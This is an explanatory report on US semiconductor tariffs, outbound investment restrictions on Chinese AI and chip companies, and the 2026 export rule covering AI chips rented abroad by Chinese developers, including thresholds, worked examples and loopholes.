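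These ceilings apply only to the sales Nvidia reported, and customs may have collected duty on more. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If all of them had passed through the United States at a customs value of just $7,500 each, the duty would have been $1.1 billion. That is more than Nvidia's reported sales for the six months could have produced even at full price, so the stockpile is hard to reconcile with the sales figures.

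Even the higher numbers are small compared with the trade that goes untaxed. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, with little or none of the duty paid on them. Hsiao attributes this to the data-center exemption. But Blackwell chips, which bring in the vast majority of Nvidia's revenue, are too powerful to fall within either tariff band, so no duty would have been due on many of those machines even without the exemption.

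### Who bears the cost

The importer pays the duty but could recover the money by raising its price. Nvidia told investors in its report for the quarter ending July 26 that it had been "unable to pass along any of the tariff" to its customers and did not expect to. Nvidia has an interest in presenting the duty as a burden, but it can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors, and there is a good economic reason to believe its claim.

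Beijing has been limiting how many H200s enter China. When the quantity is fixed, the price in China depends on what buyers will pay for the chips that get in. A duty paid in the United States doesn't change what they will pay, so it comes out of the seller's profit. With gross margins around 75 percent, Nvidia can absorb the duty and still profit on each sale.

Prices in China suggest that buyers would pay more. In October 2026 a university purchase listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is about $62,000 at 7 yuan to the dollar, or twice the hypothetical price used above. A mainland quote for an eight-chip server had also roughly tripled in a year. These are market prices, not Nvidia's own, so much of the difference may go to distributors and resellers. That would explain how Nvidia could fail to pass on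 the duty while Chinese users paid far more than before.

The duty could persuade a buyer to choose a Chinese chip only if Nvidia passed it on. In the example, the H200 would then cost $37,500 instead of $30,000. On computing power alone, a Chinese chip with three-quarters of the H200's TPP, roughly the level of Huawei's Ascend 910C, would be worth $22,500 to a buyer who could get an H200 for $30,000, and $28,125 to one who had to pay $37,500. The duty would change the decision only if the Chinese chip's price was between those two figures. Chinese makers seldom publish prices for their AI chips, so it is hard to tell how often that happens. The cost of moving software from Nvidia's platform would further narrow the range of cases in which the duty mattered, and the duty would not affect the choice of a buyer who cannot get Beijing's approval for an H200.

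If the customs value equals the price, Nvidia keeps $22,500 from a $30,000 sale to China after the duty, and the full $30,000 from a sale to an exempt American data center. The duty therefore gives Nvidia a reason to serve American customers first, which is also the aim of the supply certifications in the licensing rule. It gives Nvidia no reason to favor American customers over buyers in other countries, because the duty doesn't apply to chips shipped to those buyers directly from Taiwan, which never enter the United States.

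### The July review and the plans for a broader tariff

The January duty was meant as the first phase of a longer plan. The commerce secretary had recommended negotiating with chip-producing countries first, then imposing a broader tariff at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American production. The president asked for a report on the negotiations by April 14, 2026. He also asked for an update by July 1 on the market for chips used in American data centers, so he could decide whether to change the duty.

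Stan (2026) reports in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the July update had not appeared by August 27. Officials may have delivered it privately and on time, because the proclamation requires the secretary to update the president but does not require anyone to publish the update.

Data-center companies are watching the update because it could lead the president to end their exemption. Stan cites a June analysis in which the Computer and Communications Industry Association estimated that applying the 25 percent rate to data centers would cost $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association represents large technology companies that would pay the duty, and its estimate seems to be based on a much wider tariff than the present one. If the president ended the exemption but kept the two performance bands, the duty would apply to H200s and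 MI325Xs for American data centers but not to the newer chips that most operators are buying.

In late August the administration was also considering wider duties that would reach consumer electronics and servers (Ramesh, 2026, *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on September 2 that he was working on a broad tariff and said that companies committing to manufacture in the United States would be exempt (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). In a television interview that day, he called the policy "targeted" and "thoughtful." Chinese analysts quoted in the Global Times replied that tariffs alone were unlikely to reshape such a global industry and could raise costs throughout it (Ma, 2026, *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*).

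The broader tariff appears to have remained a plan in late November. 안 (2026) reported in South Korea's Electronic Times on November 26 that when the US Trade Representative set out new tariffs aimed at foreign overcapacity, it left out semiconductors because Section 232 already covered them. For chips bound for China, the terms of any second phase would matter more than its rate. Wider performance bands could extend the tariff to the H100 and MI300X, while relief for companies that invest in American factories could reduce what Nvidia owes on an H200.

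## How the US screens investment in Chinese AI and chip companies

Since January 2, 2025, the Treasury Department's Outbound Investment Security Program has banned some American investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum-computing companies and required investors to report others. In October 2026, nine months after BIS eased its policy on H200 chips, Treasury proposed to ban most private American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI.

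### Why a government that sells chips would restrict capital

A $75 million funding round would pay for 2,500 H200s at the hypothetical price of $30,000 each used earlier, not counting servers and electricity. ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) quotes Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors a hard line on China, as saying that capital "can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can".

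But China has plenty of its own money, so Treasury also worries about the help that comes with American investment. A good venture capital firm introduces a young company to customers, helps it recruit, advises on products and attracts other investors by lending its name. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) quotes Treasury as saying that the program targets deals that "present a likelihood of conveying both capital and intangible benefits". This is why Americans may still buy listed shares. A pension fund that buys stock on the Hong Kong exchange gives the company no advice, and its money usually goes to another shareholder.

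Restricting investment in Chinese chip companies is consistent with selling H200s to China. Officials hope those sales will keep Chinese developers on American hardware, and American funding for a Chinese rival to Nvidia would work against that. The policy is less consistent for AI developers, because BIS may license H200s for a company in which Treasury forbids Americans to invest. A defender could reply that Washington can stop further chip shipments but can't undo the transfer of advice and contacts from American investors. American owners of a Chinese lab would also have a financial reason to oppose controls on it.

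### Who must comply, and with which companies

The rules bind "US persons": citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains that the rules also cover foreign companies that a US person controls, either by holding more than half of the voting power or by serving as general partner, managing partner or investment adviser. An American firm must report its foreign subsidiary's deals as if they were its own, and must take all reasonable steps to prevent any that are banned.

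The program covers companies that do certain work in AI, chips or quantum computing and have their headquarters, main place of business or registration in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. It also covers companies elsewhere that are at least half Chinese-owned. It can also cover a parent company if such a business accounts for more than half of the parent's revenue, income or spending.

The program covers share purchases, convertible notes, loans that carry ownership-like rights, joint ventures, new facilities in China, and stakes in foreign funds that will probably invest there.

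An American fund decides for itself whether its deal is lawful, after what the rule calls a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" into the Chinese company, whereas a chip exporter would apply for permission. If the deal requires only notice, the fund has 30 days after closing to file it. Because Treasury learns of the deal after the Chinese company has the money, the notice does not stop the deal. If the deal is banned, the fund can proceed lawfully only with a national-interest exemption.

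### The thresholds in force

For AI models, the current regulations rely partly on training compute, the total number of computing operations used to train a model. They ban investment in a company that develops a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data consist mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. An investor must give notice if the model is trained with more than 10^23 operations.

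A cluster of 10,000 H200 chips running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed would perform 10^25 operations in about a month, and a cluster of 100 would perform 10^23 in the same time.

The program also bans investment in companies whose AI is meant for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. Investors must give notice if the AI is meant for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots. A company that develops a small model for translating menus falls outside the program.

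The 10^25-operation threshold has become too high to cover every top model. DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese labs, trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. The usual estimate multiplies those two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. An American who bought a stake in DeepSeek on the basis of V3 would only have had to file a notice, although V3 was among the best openly available models in the world.

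For chips, the bans cover companies that do any of the following:

- design chips above the strictest export-control threshold, which combines TPP and performance density;
- manufacture logic chips at the 16/14-nanometer generation or better, or advanced memory;
- package chips with advanced techniques;
- make chip-design software or the main machines for chip factories.

Companies that design, make or package less advanced chips fall in the notice tier.

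A separate clause bans investment in companies that build, sell or install large supercomputers, defined as those that can perform 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations per second) on 64-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. By Nvidia's specifications, between 1,500 and 3,000 H200s would reach that threshold, depending on which of the chip's two 64-bit speeds one counts. The clause would probably cover the internet company in the earlier example, with 10,000 H200s near Beijing, so installing chips that BIS licensed could bar private American investors from investing in it.

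### What the COINS Act changed

The program began as an executive order that President Biden issued in August 2023 under emergency powers, so a later president could have withdrawn it. The COINS Act, which became law on December 18, 2025, gave it a statutory basis for seven years. The act requires Treasury to write new regulations within 450 days, and the 2025 rules remain in force until those take effect.

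Congress added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the list of countries. HSF Kramer doubts this will matter much, because American sanctions already restrict business with all of them. Congress also added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the list of technologies. The supercomputing addition changes less than it seems to, because the existing rule already has the 100-petaflop clause.

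Other changes matter more in practice. The act covers companies under a Chinese party's "direction or control", even without majority ownership. It also applies to Americans who knowingly direct a reportable deal by a foreign firm, whereas the earlier rule covered only deals that would be illegal for a US person. It authorizes $150 million a year for Treasury for two years. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) compares that with about $45 million in fiscal 2025 for the much older and better-known committee that screens foreign investment in the United States.

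The act lets Treasury ban AI deals or require notice of them, but leaves the department to decide which kinds of AI are covered.

### The proposal of October 22, 2026

WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) says Treasury's draft rule would ban Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. That would be a major change from the current rule, which relies on three compute thresholds and a list of uses, but WilmerHale's reading appears to be right. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) also describes "a flat prohibition" and says Treasury dropped the thresholds because the technology was moving too fast for a single benchmark. Stan's *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (2026) notes that, according to Treasury's fact sheet, investors could no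 longer make AI deals just by reporting them.

The clause may reach further than "any AI system" suggests. Rhodium reads the draft's definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, humanoid and industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. A Chinese maker of warehouse robots could be as closed to American funds as DeepSeek. Much would then depend on the word "develop", which the current regulations define to include design and substantive modification. A company that only subscribes to someone else's chatbot would presumably stay outside the clause, but one that adapts an open model for its own product might be covered.

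The draft would also ban investment in makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside AI processors, and of radiation-hardened chips. Existing rules ban investment in companies that make parts and materials solely for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits. The draft would extend that ban to inputs for the older deep-ultraviolet machines, on which Chinese factories depend. It would also expand coverage of compound semiconductors, which use materials such as gallium nitride and silicon carbide, to include development as well as manufacturing.

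For data centers, Treasury's draft covers the links between chips, which BIS's performance ceilings do not. It would ban investment in companies that make photonic chips and optical components, which carry data as light, and in companies that package optics with processors. Investors would have to notify Treasury of investments in interconnects for high-performance computing.

| What the Chinese company does | Since January 2, 2025 | Proposed |
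|---|---|---|
| Develops a model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Ban | Ban |
| Develops a model trained with 10^23 to 10^25 operations | Notice | Ban |
| Develops a smaller AI system for cybersecurity or robot control | Notice | Ban |
| Develops any other AI system | No duty | Ban |
| Designs chips above the strictest export-control threshold | Ban | Ban |
| Makes high-bandwidth memory or optical parts for data centers | Not listed by name | Ban |
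| Makes interconnects for high-performance computing | Not listed by name | Notice |
| Designs, makes or packages other chips | Notice | Notice |

Investment in a chip company in the notice tier is already banned if the company is on the Entity List or certain other government blacklists. Treasury's draft would add the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list, and would also apply the test to the company's affiliates and subsidiaries. The addition would have little effect on AI developers, since the draft bans investment in them anyway.

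The draft also tries to stop companies from avoiding the rules by moving their registered office. Manus, a maker of AI agents, started in China and moved to Singapore. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, led a $75 million funding round in Manus in 2025, Foreign Investment Watch (2025) reported. Treasury opened a review of the deal but struggled to justify it, according to Rhodium. Under the draft, a company's "principal place of business" would include wherever it does its main work, and a company would count as Chinese if a Chinese citizen could direct its management by contract. Both changes would have made it easier to argue against the Manus deal, as would treating agent software as AI in its own right.

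### Exceptions and timetable

The proposal would still let Americans buy publicly traded securities. The current exception for these purchases applies only if the investor gains no rights beyond the ordinary protections of a minority shareholder, so a stock purchase that comes with a board seat does not qualify. Sidley's *Treasury Clarifies Outbound Investment Regulations with New FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities* (2026) summarizes the new guidance Treasury issued on December 23, 2025, to clarify the exception.

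The current rules also let a limited partner, who supplies money to a venture fund but does not run it, commit up to $2 million, or more if the fund promises by contract not to use that money for covered deals. Other exceptions cover shares given to employees as pay and some transfers between a parent and its subsidiaries. The COINS Act adds exceptions for ordinary bank lending and similar financial services, and lets Treasury exempt small deals. In the draft, Treasury set the threshold at $50,000, ABC News reports.

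Comments on the proposal close on December 7, 2026, and the act requires final regulations to be published by March 13, 2027. The regulations will set their own effective date. They would not apply to deals completed before that date, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

### One deal under both rules

Suppose a venture fund in San Francisco wants to pay $20 million for 4 percent of a private AI lab in Beijing. The lab sells a coding assistant and trained its best model with 3 × 10^24 operations, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The fund has found no sign that the lab does military work.

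Under the rules in force, a US fund that buys shares in a Chinese AI lab is making a covered deal. If the lab's training run is above the notice threshold but below the ban threshold, the fund can close the deal but must file a notice within 30 days. It can also send a partner to Beijing every month to advise the founders. If the lab later crosses the ban threshold by training a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, the fund can keep its shares but cannot join the next funding round.

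The proposal would bar the fund from buying the stake, regardless of the model's size. If the fund bought it anyway, Treasury could fine the fund and force it to sell.

Small changes to the facts give different answers:

| Change to the deal | Present rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Notice | Ban |
| The lab's largest model took only 5 × 10^22 operations | No duty | Ban |
| The lab is on the Entity List | Ban | Ban |
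| The fund invests $40,000 | Notice | No duty |
| The lab goes public and the fund buys ordinary shares on the exchange | No duty | No duty |

The last row shows the largest gap in both versions. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese model developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and each raised more than $500 million. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but the exception for listed securities still applies to its traded shares.

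One advantage of the proposed flat ban is that the fund's lawyers would need to know only whether the company develops AI. Under the present rule, the legality of a deal can depend on how many operations a lab used in training, which outsiders can rarely verify.

### How much American money reached Chinese AI companies

*U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (Weinstein and Luong, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the best-known count of these investments, which predates the screening program. It counted 401 deals with American participants between 2015 and 2021, about 17 percent of all investments in Chinese AI companies. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of the total, but that includes money from Chinese and other investors in the same rounds, so the American share was smaller, perhaps much smaller.

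In a narrower count in 2024, the House select committee on China examined five American venture firms and concluded that they alone had put about $1.9 billion into Chinese AI companies. Much of the money in both counts went to an earlier generation of companies, including makers of facial-recognition software, so neither total is good evidence of who is paying for today's language models.

American venture investment in China had fallen steeply by the time the program began. Sequoia, one of the largest American investors there, split off its Chinese business, now called HSG, while the select committee was scrutinizing it. HSG was an early investor in Manus. Splits like this make the money harder to trace, because a fund can keep its people and contacts in China after it stops being American.

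The US Treasury received about 100 notices covering AI and chips in the roughly 21 months from January 2025, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That is fewer than five a month, from venture firms, asset managers, banks and individuals. The count does not suggest a large number of deals, but it leaves out listed shares, deals that investors failed to report, and any AI company too small to require notice. It also gives no dollar amounts.

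### What the program has stopped, and who else can pay

Treasury has announced one penalty under its outbound investment program, a $200,000 fine against Amidi, the parent of the startup investor Plug and Play. In April 2025 a Chinese fund belonging to Amidi invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi did not report the investment, and Treasury found it through its own market monitoring, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Treasury imposed the fine in July 2026 and announced it on October 7, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

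Amidi was fined for failing to file a notice. Its fund could lawfully have made the investment if it had filed one. Noematrix kept the money it received. The fine was more than twice the amount invested, which suggests that Treasury wanted other investors to pay attention. It was still well within the legal limit, which in 2025 was the larger of about $378,000 and twice the value of the deal.

A ban mainly deters deals before anyone proposes them, which leaves no record. For example, a fund that invests in Bangalore startups instead because of the rule does not report that choice to Treasury. But the program can hardly account for the whole decline in American investment, because most of it happened before the program began, when Beijing was cracking down on its own technology companies and investors were already worried about American policy.

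Chinese AI companies have had sources of money other than US investors. The hedge fund High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, and in January 2025 state-backed investors set up a national AI fund with about 60 billion yuan (more than $8 billion). Liang Wenfeng, who founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. His case is unusual because few founders have a hedge fund, but it suggests that an investment ban may not substitute for a chip ban.

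Gulf investors have been less prominent. The Financial Times reported in May 2024 that Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, had joined a round of about $400 million in Zhipu. Because that deal came before the American program took effect, it shows that Gulf money was available but not that it replaced American money. It is also unclear from these investments whether a Saudi or state-owned fund gives a lab the same help with hiring and foreign customers as an American investor would. If Treasury is right that this help matters more than the cash, the ban could have some effect even where other investors match every dollar.

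### Objections from investors, and the question of Trump's deals

According to the Congressional Research Service, business groups supported the original program partly because it was narrow, and some already worried that foreign firms would take over whatever Americans had to give up in China. A ban on all AI investment would add to those worries, because it would cover harmless products along with dangerous ones and European funds could still buy the same stakes. The COINS Act directs Treasury to adopt "the least burdensome alternative that achieves regulatory objectives", and investors could argue that a higher compute threshold would be less burdensome. Treasury could answer that V3 shows how much a lab can do below any such threshold.

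Jason Chipman of WilmerHale, a firm that sells compliance advice, told the Associated Press that the rule "will require more substantial compliance programs to manage risk". The rule would also require an American executive at a non-American company to notify Treasury personally of any reportable deal that he or she knowingly directs. Rhodium thinks such duties could make companies see American staff as a liability, and expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt matching rules.

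Rhodium concludes from the proposal that competition with China over technology will set "hard limits" on Trump's willingness to give up controls in exchange for deals. Some good evidence supports this. Congress required Treasury to write a rule, but Treasury chose to include a ban on investment in all AI and to add biotechnology, neither of which Congress required. Treasury also directed the November rule on rented chips, so it has pushed for tighter controls twice in a month.

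However, the proposal is not binding, and Trump has reversed a control quickly before, going from denying H200 sales to conditionally allowing them in five weeks. He and President Xi Jinping have extended their trade truce into January 2027, two months before the final rule is due. The COINS Act allows the Treasury secretary to exempt categories of deals in the national interest and the department to decide where bans apply. A president could have Treasury restore the notice tier for ordinary commercial AI as a concession to Beijing, without asking Congress.

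## How licensing reaches chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Until November 19, 2026, a Chinese developer could avoid most of the licensing rules by renting chips abroad. It needed a license, which BIS would normally refuse, to buy B200s for Beijing or for its own subsidiary in Malaysia, but it could lawfully rent thousands of them from a Malaysian company. The rule that took effect that day requires a license for such rentals above a certain size. It also requires one for most advanced chips going to five countries, even if no Chinese customer is involved.

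### How renting worked

A data center company in Malaysia would buy Nvidia servers without a license, because neither the company nor the country fell under the controls. It would then rent them to a Chinese developer, whose engineers logged in from China. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and only data and finished models crossed the border. In 2014, BIS reaffirmed its 2009 view that its regulations did not cover such access, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

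The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data, because sending it over the internet would have taken too long. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers there. In November 2025 the Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. A month later the Financial Times reported that a Japanese operator had set aside most of a 15,000-chip Blackwell site in Osaka for Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies.

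The best-known supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, helped arrange $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips. At the hypothetical price of $30,000 used earlier, that would buy 400,000 H200s. These deals are a poor measure of how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad, though, because US officials suspect that Megaspeed sent some of its chips on to China.

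There seems to be no reliable public estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The contracts are private, and before November nobody had to report them to BIS. The closest available figure is for AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, which the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked at $12.58 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At a hypothetical $3 per chip per hour, that would rent about 160,000 chips for three years. The figure could overstate Chinese demand, because the rule also disrupts projects in Southeast Asia that have no Chinese customers. It could also be too low, because existing services have until February to get a license and many may still be running.

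### The guidance of May 31, 2026

Six months before the rule, BIS addressed the separate question of whether a Chinese company still needed a license to buy chips for its own data center abroad. Some exporters had wondered whether that November 2023 requirement had lapsed along with the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS answered in its guidance that the requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States because it predated the Diffusion Rule. BIS's June follow-up, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), confirmed that the guidance also covers servers and other products containing the controlled chips. The guidance referred exporters to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, so BIS probably suspected that some had already shipped without a license. The guidance did not require legitimate data centers to switch off chips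 they already had.

The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips, because it concerned who received the chips rather than who used them. If anything, it gave them another reason to rent, since a developer that could no longer claim that the law on buying chips was unclear could still rent them from a Malaysian provider.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Some members of Congress wanted to control the renting itself. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate. Lawler told Congress that access through the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

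The bill would let BIS control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act. BIS would still have to write the rules, and the bill itself would not ban any particular rental. The Senate had not passed the bill when the administration acted on its own in November.

Existing law plainly covers moving a chip to another country, but BIS had said for 17 years that using one over a network was not an export. The November rule avoids this problem by controlling delivery of the chip instead of remote access to it. A company now needs a license to deliver a chip to a data center if it knows the data center will supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese customers.

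This approach appears to leave out data centers in the United States. A chip shipped from an American warehouse to a data center in Virginia is never exported, so a Chinese company could presumably rent it without triggering the new requirement. The House bill could let BIS close that gap because it defines remote access by the user's location relative to the chip.

### What needs a license since November 19

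The new control covers advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It applies when the data center will provide access, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The total access must exceed 12,000,000 TPP, the rule's threshold for a "significant" volume.

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes this as "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train and run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It is hard to dispute that this risk exists wherever the chips are located, because a model trained in Malaysia is just as useful to a Chinese military laboratory as one trained near Beijing. The argument is stronger for Blackwell chips than for H200s, which BIS has been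 willing to license for China itself.

The table shows how the rule changes some simple arrangements.

| Arrangement | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer's Malaysian subsidiary buys 1,000 H200s | License | License |
| A Malaysian company buys 1,000 H200s to rent to the developer | No license | License |
| A Malaysian company buys 1,000 H200s for Malaysian customers | No license | License |
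| An American cloud company installs 1,000 H200s in Malaysia for Malaysian customers | No license | No license, if the required reports are filed |
| The American company later rents those H200s to the Chinese developer | No license | License |
| A Japanese company buys 500 H200s for a site in Japan and rents them to the developer | No license | No license |

The Malaysian company with only Malaysian customers needs a license because of the separate rule for five countries, described below. The Japanese company does not need one, because 500 H200s are below the threshold.

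### How many chips 12,000,000 TPP is

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so at most 757 of them stay under the threshold. H200s usually come in servers of eight, which makes the practical limit 94 servers.

Nvidia sells its newer chips mainly in racks of 72 that work as one machine. The version of the B200 in these racks is slightly faster than the one in the earlier tables. The figures below are calculated from Nvidia's published specifications. The figures for Vera Rubin, which Nvidia scheduled for the second half of 2026, are preliminary.

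| System | TPP per chip | TPP per server or rack | Most that fit under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 server (8 chips) | 15,832 | 126,656 | 94 servers |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 40,000 | 2,880,000 | 4 racks |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 60,000 | 4,320,000 | 2 racks |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | about 140,000 | about 10,080,000 | 1 rack |

The GB300's high figure comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers, which developers use mostly to run finished models. Because the highest result counts, a customer that wanted the rack for training at higher precision would reach the limit sooner than the computing power it could use would suggest. Nvidia also advertises a faster 4-bit speed for running models on Rubin, and a single rack would exceed the limit if BIS counted that speed.

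All three of the rentals reported in 2025 would have exceeded the threshold. If the 300 servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s or H200s, they totaled about three times the threshold. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia came to nearly eight times the threshold, and the whole Osaka site to about 45 times.

Below the threshold, a Chinese lab can still rent enough chips at one site without a license to train a model that would have been impressive at the end of 2024, but it would struggle to train a leading model of late 2026. With 757 H200s running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, a developer could repeat the 3.3 × 10^24 operations that DeepSeek used to train V3 in about four months. Reaching 10^25 operations would take more than a year.

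### Linked data centers and later changes of use

An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing the chips among several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning facilities that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If an operator rents 400 H200s to Chinese customers in Singapore and another 400 in Malaysia, and the two sites are linked, they count as 800 chips and the operator needs a license, whereas two sites that run independently would each be at about half the limit.

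The word "aggregate" suggests that all of a site's Chinese customers also count together. Ten customers with 100 H200s each would put a data center over the limit, although none of them could train a very large model. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. It also lists the threshold and how computing power is added up as issues for public comment.

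The rule also applies to chips that arrived for another purpose. Export law already treats a change in how a product is used, or who uses it, as a "transfer" within the foreign country, even if the product stays where it is. A data center that bought 5,000 H200s for Malaysian banks and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese lab therefore needs a license. Whichever company controls the chips at that point must get the license, even if it had no part in the original sale.

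The new control also sets no minimum share of American parts, so an operator cannot avoid it by arguing that they make up only a small share of a foreign-built server. In many other cases, a small share would take a product outside the export regulations.

### Existing services and the review of applications

Data centers that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies when the rule appeared must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, if they want to continue. New deliveries did not get this grace period. According to AIAIAI.FYI's account of the SemiAnalysis research, goods already on their way on November 19 can still arrive under the old terms until December 21 if they meet certain conditions.

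Under the rule, an operator that keeps serving Chinese customers without a license after February will "face future export restrictions". This probably means that BIS would stop it from getting more American chips. That is a serious threat to a company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much less of one to a company that has already bought every chip it wants and expects to earn its money back from a single Chinese tenant.

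BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial if it applied to buy B200s, but a Malaysian company that applied to buy the same chips and rent them to the developer would not. Renting is therefore still easier than buying, at least on paper, and it may be the only way for a Chinese company to seek access to Blackwell chips with a reasonable chance of approval.

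One argument for treating rented chips differently from owned ones is that a foreign owner can cut off a Chinese renter, whereas chips that a Chinese company owns are hard to take back. But the standard also leaves the administration free to refuse nearly every application or, if relations with Beijing improved, to approve most of them, without changing the rule.

### The exception for recommender systems

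The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show each user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Without the exception, TikTok might have needed a license to run its app in Southeast Asia because its parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese.

The exception depends on what the chips are doing, which can change within minutes. ByteDance also develops some of China's leading AI models. A cluster that recommends videos during the day could train a language model at night, and a company renting out the chips while respecting its customer's privacy would see only that they were busy. Electricity use and network traffic can reveal something about the work, but recommender systems increasingly use the same kind of neural network as chatbots, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

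### The license requirement for five countries

The second main part of the rule requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even for a local hospital, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

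Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore fill a data center in Malaysia without applying to BIS, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a license. The exemption does not cover the control on Chinese customers, so Microsoft would still need a license to rent more than 757 of those H200s to ByteDance.

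This part of the rule makes up for some weaknesses in the other part. When a new company in Johor orders 10,000 chips, BIS can now ask who owns it and who its customers are before the chips arrive. Previously, BIS might have learned about the company only after a tip or a newspaper report.

The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese chip designer to order advanced processors through an office in Singapore. A manufacturer such as TSMC must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-center chip unless it can show otherwise. The rule gives it fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is in one of the same countries subject to the license requirement.

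### Where the rule can fail

Ownership is the easiest thing to hide. In the 2025 case with the hard drives, the Chinese company first rented servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. When the data center's operator became nervous about American scrutiny, the company registered a new business in Malaysia with three local directors and an offshore holding company as its parent, the Wall Street Journal reported. An operator that checked only the company register would have found no Chinese connection. Such an arrangement would break the rule, which covers indirect ownership and indirect access, but the rule can't be enforced until someone discovers the connection.

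Splitting contracts among unrelated operators may be legal. A developer could rent 750 H200s from each of ten operators and have 7,500 chips, about ten times the limit, without any single data center crossing it. This would be a bad way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and links between distant sites are slow. It would work much better for serving chatbot users, generating training data or running many small experiments. It is unclear how the rule would apply if the developer connected the ten sites with its own software. The rule counts digital links, but each operator might know only about its own 750 chips.

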